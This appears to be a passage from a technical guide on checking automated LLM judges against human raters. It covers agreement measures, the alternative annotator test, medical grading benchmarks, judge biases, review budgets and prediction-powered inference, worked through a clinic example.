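For each benchmark, He and colleagues used the judge that the original study had found best: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The original studies pooled the human ratings into a single label for each item. The researchers used the median rating and measured how well the judge agreed with it. They then held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores.

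| Task and criterion | Raters with each other | Held-out human with pooled label | Judge with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
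| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge falls behind the held-out human on all nine rows, though the gap is only 0.03 for the "why" of commit messages and within the margin of error for readability. It appears to beat people on the last two rows if one compares it instead with the raters' agreement with each other.

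An overall figure also hides how much the raters disagreed about particular items. All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages for "what" and 21% for "why". Their scores spanned at least two points on 45% of messages for "what" and 50% for "why". Automated judges often seem to outperform humans on such disputed items. For the disputed "why" scores, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. Most of that lead came from comparing GPT-4 with a pooled label instead of individual raters. A held-out human compared with a pooled label reached 0.57, and the remaining gap was within the margin of error. When the researchers scored GPT-4 and the held-out human against the same pooled label, the human was ahead by 0.04, also within the margin of error.

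### Why disputed items flatter the judge

Comparing a judge with a held-out human is still unfair if the ratings used in the comparison also determine which items count as disputed. Suppose the clinic selects every draft to which two doctors gave opposite labels. On those drafts, the doctors agree with each other 0% of the time. Any label the judge gives matches one of the two doctors, so its average agreement with them is 50%, even if it picks labels at random. The judge appears to do better than the doctors because the clinic selected only drafts on which they disagreed.

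He and colleagues found this effect in ratings of summaries' content. On summaries to which all three raters had given different scores, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out human by 0.43 in both Java and Python. The researchers then tested a human in the judge's place by holding out one rater, using the other two to select disputed summaries, and comparing the held-out rater with those two. This human led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its original lead is therefore no evidence that it judges difficult summaries better than people do.

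The original judges are old, so He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems that combine ratings from several AI agents. Each of the five agreed with the pooled labels better than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. Nearly all their overall scores were significantly below the held-out human's. The main exception was readability, where the two multi-agent systems scored 0.52 and 0.46 against the human's 0.40, but these differences were within the margin of error.

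A team can't assume that replacing an old judge with a stronger model will bring its judgments closer to those of its human raters. Newer models could still judge software well under other conditions. The researchers reused the original studies' instructions word for word, while a team building its own judge would revise them on a tuning set, and there are models newer than these three.

For teams that need a single score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures how far the judge's scores are from individual human scores, on a scale where 0 matches random scoring and 1 matches the distance between human raters. Items on which people agree closely get more weight, and items on which they agree no better than random scores get none. Suppose three people all give an item a 5 on a five-point scale and the judge gives it a 4. If all five scores are equally common, a random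 score would be two points away on average. The judge is one point away, halfway between that and the human raters' distance of zero, so it scores 0.5 on that item. A score above 1 means that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, which doesn't make it more accurate.

The researchers recommend using an automated judge only for the criteria and levels of rater consensus where it has proved reliable, and leaving contested items to people. But nobody knows which new drafts are contested until several people have rated them, so the clinic would have to predict this from the topic. For example, it could send messages about low mood to a clinician because its doctors have often disagreed about them.

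### The alternative annotator test

A held-out human gives the clinic something to compare the judge with, but doesn't say how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs.
2. Leave one person out. For each output, count how many of the remaining people the judge matches and how many the left-out person matches.
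3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a margin from the person's share, to reflect the higher cost of human labels. Then test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the result.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

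Suppose three of the clinic's doctors label 100 drafts. The judge matches the other two doctors better than Dr Reid does on 10 drafts, Dr Reid matches them better on 14, and they tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 86% and Dr Reid's is 90%. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the judge's share has to exceed 75%, and the probability of exceeding it by this much by chance is about 1%. If the judge gets the same result against one of the other doctors, it passes the whole test, even though it did slightly worse than both.

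If the judge passes, the clinic can conclude that, for this criterion and this kind of draft, the judge represents the panel's shared opinion well enough to be a reasonable alternative to hiring another rater like them. A pass doesn't show that the panel is right, that the judge is better than a doctor, or that it can replace a decision the doctors reach together. The result also depends on the choice of margin, since the judge in the example would have failed without one.

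A more serious problem is that when failures are rare, a judge can pass the test without finding any. Suppose all three doctors fail the same three drafts out of 100, and the judge approves every draft. It ties with each doctor on 97 drafts and loses on three, so its share is 97% against each doctor's 100%. With a margin of 15 points, it passes the test easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for unbalanced labels. The clinic could use that or run the test on a batch with many failures, and should report the true positive rate in either case.

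In the original experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets. A later version of the test has been harder to pass. Omar and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the first test, designed it for projects in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall no lower than 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this limit in about 95% or more of the samples.

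This version would catch the judge that passes everything. When the three doctors agree on which three drafts fail, alpha is 1. Replacing one doctor's label on each draft with a pass lowers alpha to about 0.49.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard instructions, the judge passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations. Choosing the best of five ways of instructing each judge raised this to 47.3%. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters' opinions have too little in common for a judge to preserve.

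### Evidence from medicine

The clinic can also look at how closely automated judges have matched physicians. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for a good reply. An AI grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion. HealthBench also has a set for testing the grader, which *MeditronFO* (2026) describes as 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians decided whether each reply in this set met a given criterion.

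Studies that label each criterion "met" or "not met" usually report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 for a single label is calculated the same way as the agreement on fails described earlier. Macro F1 counts both labels equally, so a grader can't score well just by choosing the more common one.

| Study | Grader | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
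|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO*, full HealthBench test set | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Agnoli and colleagues, 3,000 HealthBench examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chinese cases | GPT-5.1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chinese cases | Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' labels | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese cases | Nine graders | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |

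The second row comes from *Does the Citation Matter?*, in which Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) checked HealthBench's original grader before using it to assess Google's AI summaries of health information. The Chinese results come from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the Japanese results come from *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026).

The largest leads call for the most caution. Hisada and colleagues measured the graders' agreement with labels adjudicated by a group that included physicians, but measured the physicians' agreement with one another before adjudication. They acknowledge that this partly explains why all nine graders scored higher than the physicians. Pooled labels gave the software judges the same advantage.

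*MeditronFO* compared them more fairly by scoring both the grader and each physician against other physicians' individual labels. The grader scored slightly higher, and its confidence interval of 0.692 to 0.705 lies above the physicians' 0.672. So on HealthBench's criteria, a current open model agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

Matching physicians as well as they match each other isn't a demanding standard when they disagree so often. If their labels were pure noise, random guesses would meet it. Macro F1 also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 counted 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians counted 51.0% and 54.3%. A grader this strict might suit a clinic that wants to catch unsafe replies, but its pass rates would make the assistant look worse than physicians think it is.

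The small Qwen3-8B model reached its higher agreement because it was trained on the physicians' labels. Without that training it scored 0.777, close to the physicians' own level. The researchers tested it on replies from 11 models not seen in training, but they split the data by model rather than by medical case, so it might do less well on new cases. The training set contained more than 52,000 decisions, so a clinic with only a few hundred labels couldn't copy this approach.

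### Why more judges help little

If an automated judge is not good enough, a team might add more judges and take a vote, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models to decide how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Many people had already labelled each item in the study's three datasets, so the researchers knew how human opinion was divided.

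Suppose 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. The panel's error on that item is the squared difference between its split and the human one. A few randomly chosen people would also get the split somewhat wrong, and their expected error is inversely proportional to their number. Li and colleagues used this to calculate how many random human labels would give the same error as the 32 models. They got 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 labels for the three datasets.

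The reason is that the models tend to be wrong about the same items. If judges' errors all vary equally and have a correlation of c, averaging m judges leaves this share of one judge's error variance:

remaining share = c + (1 − c) / m

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging three judges leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance, averaging 32 leaves about 42%, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave 40%. In the study, between 34% and 44% of the variance remained after averaging all 32 models, compared with about 3% if their errors had been uncorrelated. The researchers extrapolate that a panel with any number of similar judges added would be worth only between 2.4 and 4.0 human labels.

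Choosing judges that differed from one another helped more than adding similar ones. In panels of five or seven models, replacing at most two members raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised its accuracy. The models removed were among the six most accurate individually, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, but the strong models had been giving the same answers as each other.

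These tasks are simpler than grading a medical reply, and matching the spread of human opinion is harder than finding the majority view. A small panel can still be useful. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three different models reduced the judges' average deviation from human ratings by 35% for the toxicity of sentences and 37% for their sentiment. Both results favour using two or three dissimilar judges over a large panel. Human labels are still needed, because the panel will unanimously pass the draft about the sore calf if every model rates "it's probably a strain" as reasonable.

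### Known biases

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier studies which found that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, because of its length or because the same model wrote it. In their own experiments, they measured how much current judges' verdicts depend on how a team sets them up, testing ten models with several sets of instructions and, for the rating tasks, several scales.

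In one task, the judge saw a difficult question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model was right. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers took the judges' verdict as the truth when at least 90% of them agreed. The kinds of errors varied far more than the accuracy did. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with minimal instructions and 52% with long, detailed ones. Among items on which nearly all the judges agreed, some judge models erred only by accepting wrong answers, while others erred only by rejecting correct ones.

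Two judges with the same 96.5% accuracy could have very different consequences for the clinic. Each makes 35 errors over 1,000 drafts. If one judge's errors are all false passes, 35 patients get faulty replies, while if the other's are all false alarms, a clinician rereads 35 good drafts. The true positive and true negative rates show this difference.

Changing only the rating scale could also shift a judge's average by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Judges that scored toxicity from −3 to 3 gave higher ratings than people did, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Having the models reason less before a verdict made no meaningful difference to accuracy, so the clinic may be able to save money there.

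Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was especially lenient. In every setup, at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them, but they didn't include answers from other developers' models for comparison. OpenAI's grader for GDPval showed a similar weakness on OpenAI's own models.

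hamel.dev nevertheless considers it usually fine to use the same model for the product and the judge, because a narrow pass/fail question leaves less room for such preferences and the test against human labels will show whether the judge is good enough. That is reasonable for a clinic that monitors one assistant. When it compares assistants built on different models, a judge that is slightly kinder to one of them can decide the winner. The clinic can check for each bias with the labels it already has, or with a few extra runs:

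| Possible bias | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Favouring the draft in a particular position | Swap the two drafts and count how often the preferred one changes |
| Favouring longer drafts | Compare the rate of false passes for long and short drafts |
| Favouring a related model | Calculate both error rates separately for each model's drafts |
| Being too lenient or too strict | Compare the number of false passes with the number of false alarms |

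### When to test the judge again

A test result applies to one judge, one criterion and one kind of draft. The clinic needs a new test when any of them changes:

- It changes the judge's model or instructions, or the provider updates the model.
- It changes the assistant's model or instructions, which can produce failures that weren't in the labelled set.
- The doctors change a rule, such as what counts as low mood.
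- The assistant starts to handle new kinds of messages, patients or languages.
- Complaints rise, an incident occurs, or the judge's pass rate moves without an obvious reason.

A new judge can change the scores even if it agrees with people as well as the old one did. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-4.1 agree about equally well with HealthBench's physicians. But when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 11.6 points higher on the hard questions and 6.4 points lower on a third set, so no single correction can reconcile the two judges' scores. If the clinic changes its judge, it should have the new one regrade some old drafts before comparing this month's pass rate with last month's.

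Between full tests, the clinic can check the judge in two ways that find different problems. It can run the judge every week on the 80 drafts from its final test, which costs $1.60 at two cents a draft and needs no new human labels. If many verdicts change, the judge has changed. This check can't detect new kinds of mistakes by the assistant, so the clinic also needs human labels on fresh drafts. Thirty random drafts a month would include only about three failures at a failure rate of 10%, too few to notice a moderate fall in the true positive rate. The clinic can combine several months' labels if nothing important has changed, or add drafts that it has reason to suspect. Some of those should be drafts the judge passed, since they include the failures it missed.

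## Deciding how many human reviews to buy

Thirty random drafts a month are also too few to measure how often the assistant fails. The number of reviews the clinic should buy depends on how precisely it needs to know the failure rate and how many human reviews a judge's verdicts can replace.

### People alone

Suppose clinicians review n randomly chosen drafts and a share p of them fail. The 95% margin of error on the failure rate is roughly:

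margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 10% of drafts fail, 100 reviews give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and 400 give about 3.

| Reviews | Cost at $5 each | Margin if 10% of drafts fail | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500 | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | $2,000 | ±2.9 points | 0.75% |
| 900 | $4,500 | ±2.0 points | 0.33% |
| 1,600 | $8,000 | ±1.5 points | 0.19% |
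| 3,600 | $18,000 | ±1.0 point | 0.08% |

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the total number of drafts. A hospital group with a million drafts a month needs about as many reviews as the clinic for the same margin of error. Under a rule such as "review 1% of drafts", the clinic would buy 100 reviews, which may be too few, and the hospital group would buy 10,000, which is probably too many.

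The last column is useful for serious errors, where the clinic hopes to find none. If 1% of drafts contained a serious error, a random sample of 300 would include none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 = 0.049). Finding none in 300 therefore puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of reviews.

If reviewers find one serious error, the clinic needs 473 reviews to claim a rate below 1%. It has to choose that number in advance, because stopping whenever the figures look good makes a lucky result more likely. The 1% limit also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch 60% of errors, finding none in 300 drafts shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7%.

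Comparing two versions takes more reviews than measuring one. The clinic needs about 1,350 reviews of each version, at a total cost of $13,500, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 7%. It often needs fewer if both versions answer the same messages, because differences between messages then affect both equally.

### One rater per draft or several

The clinic could spend 300 reviews on 300 drafts, or have three clinicians rate each of 100 drafts. For estimating an average score, one rater per draft is better. With B reviews in total and k raters per draft, the clinic covers B / k drafts, and the variance of its estimate (the square of its standard error) is:

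variance = (k × variation between drafts + variation between raters) / B

Rater error adds the same amount to the variance however the clinic divides the reviews, because the average always includes B ratings. Differences between drafts add k times as much with k raters per draft as with one, because the clinic sees fewer drafts. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the two kinds of variation are equal, and using three raters per draft doubles the variance. The clinic would then need 300 reviews to get the precision that 150 would give with one rater per draft.

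The same advice applies when choosing between two options. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to find the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two groups. An automated judge that passes or fails drafts is a classifier, so the result applies when the clinic uses human labels to choose between two judges.

Suppose each human label is right 80% of the time. Wrong labels then shrink the better judge's average lead to 60% of its true size. A majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time and preserves 79% of the lead, about 1.3 times as much as single labels do. But labelling three times as many drafts once each improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Voting among three raters can increase the lead by at most 1.5 times, however accurate the labels are, so the extra drafts help more.

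Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier when the budget is large enough. They also searched nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies without finding an exception. Their proof assumes that raters are right more often than wrong on every item, that their mistakes don't favour the worse classifier, and that extra items cost almost nothing.

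Dorner and Hardt make an exception for measuring the exact error rate of one system. Suppose 10% of the clinic's drafts fail, and each clinician catches 90% of failures but wrongly fails 5% of good drafts. With one clinician per draft, the measured failure rate will average 13.5%, however many drafts the clinic has reviewed. With a majority vote of three, it will average 10.4%. The formula for averages doesn't count errors that lean in one direction, because it uses the average of raters' judgments as the target. Dorner and Hardt suggest that a cheaper kind of voting, which collects two labels and buys a third only if they conflict, might also compete with single labels.

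Several raters are also worth paying for when each new output is expensive. In the formula for averages, the best number of raters is:

k = √((cost of an output × variation between raters) / (cost of a review × variation between drafts))

The clinic should have three clinicians rate each test conversation with the assistant if it pays an actor $45 per conversation and clinicians $5 per review, and if scores vary as much between conversations as between clinicians rating the same conversation.

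### When the split of opinion matters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the smallest adequate budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item, which seems to contradict the advice to use one rater. Two of them, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to judging a restaurant. Either 1,000 people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals.

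The researchers fitted a simulator to real ratings and used it to compare two imaginary models. One gave answers in the same proportions as the human raters, while the other's proportions were slightly off. They varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from 1 to 500, looking for the smallest total number of labels needed to tell the models apart at the usual level of statistical significance.

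| Ratings | When the test compares majority answers | When the test compares the split of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, rated in 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
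| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

In the middle column, one or two raters were enough for four of the five sets of ratings, which fits Dorner and Hardt's result. The fifth set had 12 possible answers, and the most common one got only about a quarter of the ratings, so one person's answer was a poor predictor of the majority's.

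The right-hand column differs because it measures how opinion divides on each item, which requires several opinions per item. Dorner and Hardt instead assume that each item has a correct label and treat disagreement as noise. Suppose the clinic asks patients whether its drafts sound cold, and 20% of the answers are yes. That could mean that a fifth of the drafts sound cold to everyone, or that every draft sounds cold to a fifth of patients. One rating per draft can't distinguish these cases, but ten per draft would. The clinic could fix the cold drafts in the first case, but in the second it might need to let patients choose a style.

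The very high rater counts are less convincing as practical advice. At 80 ratings per item, 500 labels cover only six chatbot conversations, and at 240 ratings per item, 250 labels cover one tweet. Six conversations can be enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers are off on every item. A real assistant may handle most messages well but fail on those about calf pain, and six drafts would probably miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of model error and didn't test their designs by collecting new ratings. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest budget that gave a significant result, the best number of raters for comparing splits fell to between one and eight.

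To estimate its failure rate, the clinic should buy one review per draft and have a second clinician rate a few dozen of the same drafts to see how much the labels depend on the rater. It should spend more on repeated ratings when it wants to know how patients differ, or when an important decision depends on a single label.

### Correcting the judge's total

An automated judge can grade all 10,000 drafts for $200, but the share it flags is not the failure rate. The judge tested earlier catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of good drafts, so it wrongly flags 5% of good drafts. Its flags come from two sources:

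flag rate = (true positive rate × failure rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − failure rate))

Solving for the failure rate gives:

failure rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (true positive rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 12.5% of drafts, the failure rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. If it flags 5.75%, the failure rate is 1%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and warn that it is sensitive to errors in the 0.80 and 0.05 rates when human labels are scarce.

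The clinic measured its judge's false alarm rate on only 40 good drafts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 17%. The corrected failure rate would be 14.6% if the false alarm rate were 1%, and zero if it were 12.5%, because false alarms would then account for every flag. Each point of error in the false alarm rate changes the result by about 1.2 points. To keep this source of error within 3 points, the clinic would need about 290 labelled good drafts, nearly three-quarters of the 400 reviews that would give the same margin without a judge.

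The measured true positive rate may also be too high, because the clinic found many of its test failures by searching for likely ones, and these may be easier to catch than the rest. If the judge catches only 60% of all failures and 10% of drafts fail, it will flag 10.5% of drafts, and the corrected estimate of the failure rate will be 7.3%.

Shen and colleagues propose estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while limiting the error rates to a plausible range based on the human labels. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods they tested. A version that allowed the error rates to vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, the result will be biased if the range excludes the true error rates.

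### Prediction-powered inference

A safer way to combine the two kinds of label is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge grades every draft, and people grade a random sample. The clinic takes the judge's average over all drafts and adds the average gap between the human and judge labels in the sample:

estimate = average judge label over all drafts + average of (human label − judge label) over the sample

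Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of all 10,000 drafts. Clinicians review a random 400 of them and fail 42, or 10.5%, while the judge flags 52 of the same 400, or 13%. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the clinicians' average score is 2.5 points below the judge's, so the estimated failure rate for all the drafts is 12.5% − 2.5% = 10%. This is lower than the clinicians' 10.5% because the sample contained slightly more flagged drafts than the full set, which suggests that it also contained slightly too many failures.

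The clinic doesn't have to calculate the judge's true positive or false alarm rate for this. A biased judge doesn't bias the estimate, because the random sample measures the total effect of its mistakes. But an inaccurate judge can make the estimate less precise. When only 1% of drafts fail, the same judge's false alarms vary so much from sample to sample that the basic PPI estimate has about five times the variance of an estimate that ignores the judge.

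The remedy is to give the judge's labels a weight, λ. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, state this version, known as PPI++, as:

estimate = average of (human label − λ × judge label) over the sample + average of (λ × judge label) over all drafts

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives basic PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For the clinic's judge, the best λ at a 10% failure rate is about 0.6, and the estimate becomes 10.2%. The margin of error is 2.9 points for 400 human reviews alone, 2.6 with basic PPI and 2.2 with the best λ. Matching the 2.2-point margin without a judge would take about 720 human reviews.

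Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes-or-no label can improve the estimate further. The judge may label two drafts "fail" even though it gives one a 55% chance of failing and the other 98%. Wang and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Hard Labels* with three models on three sets of social science texts, estimating how the frequency of a label differed between sources or places. After a PPI-style correction with the same human labels, probabilities gave 3.4% to 20.8% less error than yes-or-no labels. Without human correction, they helped in only five of nine comparisons.

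A team with several judges can also mix them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues use a small first sample to learn how the judges' scores relate to the trusted score and to one another, then calculate how often to use each. Their method relied mostly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added more expensive ones as it grew.

### How many reviews a judge can replace

PPI is a way to analyse labels the clinic already has. Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses a closely related method to work out how many human labels to buy. Kim includes the human labels in the result because the goal is still to estimate what people would have said about every output. Teams often leave them out after comparing a judge with people on a convenient sample and deciding that the judge agrees well enough.

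The calculation needs three numbers. The first is n*, the number of reviews the clinic would buy if it had no judge. The second is N, the number of outputs the judge will grade. The third is R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews needed for the same precision:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

If the judge's grades explain 70% of the variance, the clinic can match the precision of 200 human reviews by having the judge grade 2,000 outputs and people review 65 of them, since 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5. Having the judge grade more outputs reduces the number of human reviews needed, but never below 200 × 0.3 = 60, because the judge's grades don't explain the other 30% of the variance.

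| Outputs the judge grades | Human reviews if R² is 70% | If R² is 50% | If R² is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93 | 134 | 190 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 106 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 102 | 181 |
| No limit | 60 | 100 | 180 |

A first review on GDPval costs $86, so 200 human reviews cost $17,200. A 70% judge reduces the number of reviews needed to 65, which cost $5,590, and 2,000 judge calls at two cents each add $40. Going from 2,000 judged outputs to 10,000 would cost $160 more and save four reviews, or $344. If each call cost $1 because the judge had to read long files, the cheapest plan would be about 1,000 judged outputs and 70 human reviews, at about $7,000.

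A 10% judge saves much less. If it judges 2,000 outputs, the 182 human reviews and the judge's fees cost about $15,700 in total, a saving of $1,500. That is less than the $3,000 the clinic spent setting up its judge. At the clinic's price of $5 a review, even the 70% judge saves only $635 on a study of this size, so it would take five such studies to recover the setup cost.

High percent agreement doesn't guarantee a high R². When the share of drafts that fail drops from 10% to 1%, the clinic's judge goes from agreeing with people on about 94% of drafts to slightly more, but its R² falls from 46% to 10%. A judge would need to catch about 90% of failures and pass 98% of good drafts to explain about 70% of the variance at a 10% failure rate.

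### Reviewing more where the judge is weak

The clinic doesn't have to review every kind of draft at the same rate. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, and its grades explain 80% of the variance in one group and 30% in the other. To match 200 human reviews, the cheapest plan reviews 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take 102 reviews.

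The saving is modest in all of the paper's cases. It is largest, at 12.9%, when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other, and is just over 2% when the figures are 60% and 30%. A poor allocation can add far more to the cost. Reviewing 150 outputs from the group where the judge is strong and 45 from the other costs more than twice as much as the cheapest plan with the same precision.

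Kim's examples assume that human ratings vary equally in both groups. That assumption fails if the clinic groups drafts by the judge's verdict. When 10% of drafts fail, people will reject 64% of the flagged drafts but only 2% of the passed ones, so ratings vary much more among the flagged drafts. With 400 reviews, the clinic would do best to use about 126 on flagged drafts and 274 on passed ones. The margin of error would be about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 when it reviews all drafts at the same rate.

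The clinic then has to weight each group by its share of all drafts. Flagged drafts make up almost a third of the sample (126 of 400) but only an eighth of all drafts. Counting all 400 equally would give a failure rate of about 22%.

### Why a judge rarely more than halves the work

For random samples and pass/fail labels, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat the best version of PPI. With that version, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − R²) labels, which gives the same minimum as Kim's formula. They also proved that R² can't exceed 50% when the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

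Here, a judge is "no better" than the model it evaluates if it agrees with the correct label on at least 50% of outputs, but on no more than the share the model gets right. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, the limit applies to a judge that agrees with people 94% of the time. That judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so its mistakes obscure the few failures it is meant to count. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four times the value of each label.

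The same judge becomes less useful for measuring the assistant as the assistant improves. When 10% of the clinic's drafts fail, the judge's agreement with people, about 94%, exceeds the assistant's 90% success rate. The limit of two therefore doesn't apply, but the judge still makes each human label worth only 1.9 labels. When 1% fail, the assistant's 99% success rate exceeds the judge's agreement with people, and each human label is worth 1.1.

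In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. On the multiple-choice questions, it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities increased the gain, raising it slightly above two for one more of the weaker models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit is mathematical, so a newer judge can exceed it only if it is better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task.

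Dorner and colleagues name two exceptions to the limit: tasks where checking is much easier than doing, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Checking whether a draft gives a deadline for seeking care is easier than writing a draft that gets this right, so a judge may do well on that criterion. The limit also applies only when every output has the same chance of review, so reviewing flagged drafts more often, as in the plan with 126 and 274 reviews, can save more than the limit allows.

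### How the estimates go wrong

All of these methods require people to review a randomly chosen sample. Suppose the clinic instead uses the 200 flagged drafts that its clinicians reread last month. The clinicians rejected 64% and the judge rejected all of them, so the average gap is −36 points. Adding that to the judge's 12.5% gives a failure rate of −23.5%. This result is obviously wrong, but other biased samples can give wrong figures that look believable. If clinicians review only drafts written during office hours, the estimate will miss problems with messages sent at night.

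The clinic can still review some kinds of draft more often if it sets each draft's chance of review in advance, keeps every chance above zero, and records them. It then weights each reviewed draft by 1 divided by its chance, so a draft that had a 10% chance counts as ten drafts. A draft that a clinician picked because it looked interesting has no known chance of review, so it can help with error analysis but doesn't belong in the estimate.

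If a pilot overestimates R², the clinic will buy too few reviews. Suppose the pilot gives an R² of 70% but the true figure is 50%. Then 65 human reviews and 2,000 judged outputs give only the precision of 126 human reviews instead of 200. At a 10% failure rate, the margin of error grows from 4.2 points to 5.2. Small pilots can easily be this far off. With 30 outputs and numerical scores, a measured R² of 70% is compatible with a true value anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%. The measured R² will also be too high if the clinic calculates it on drafts it used to tune the judge.

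Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or trying several plausible values. For a margin of 3 points, the clinic would need 400 reviews without a judge. If the judge evaluates all 10,000 drafts, the clinic would need 219 reviews at the judge's R² of 46%, or 284 if it plans for 30%. The extra 65 reviews cost $325. A wrong R² makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so a clinic that calculates the margin from the final data can tell if it bought too few reviews.

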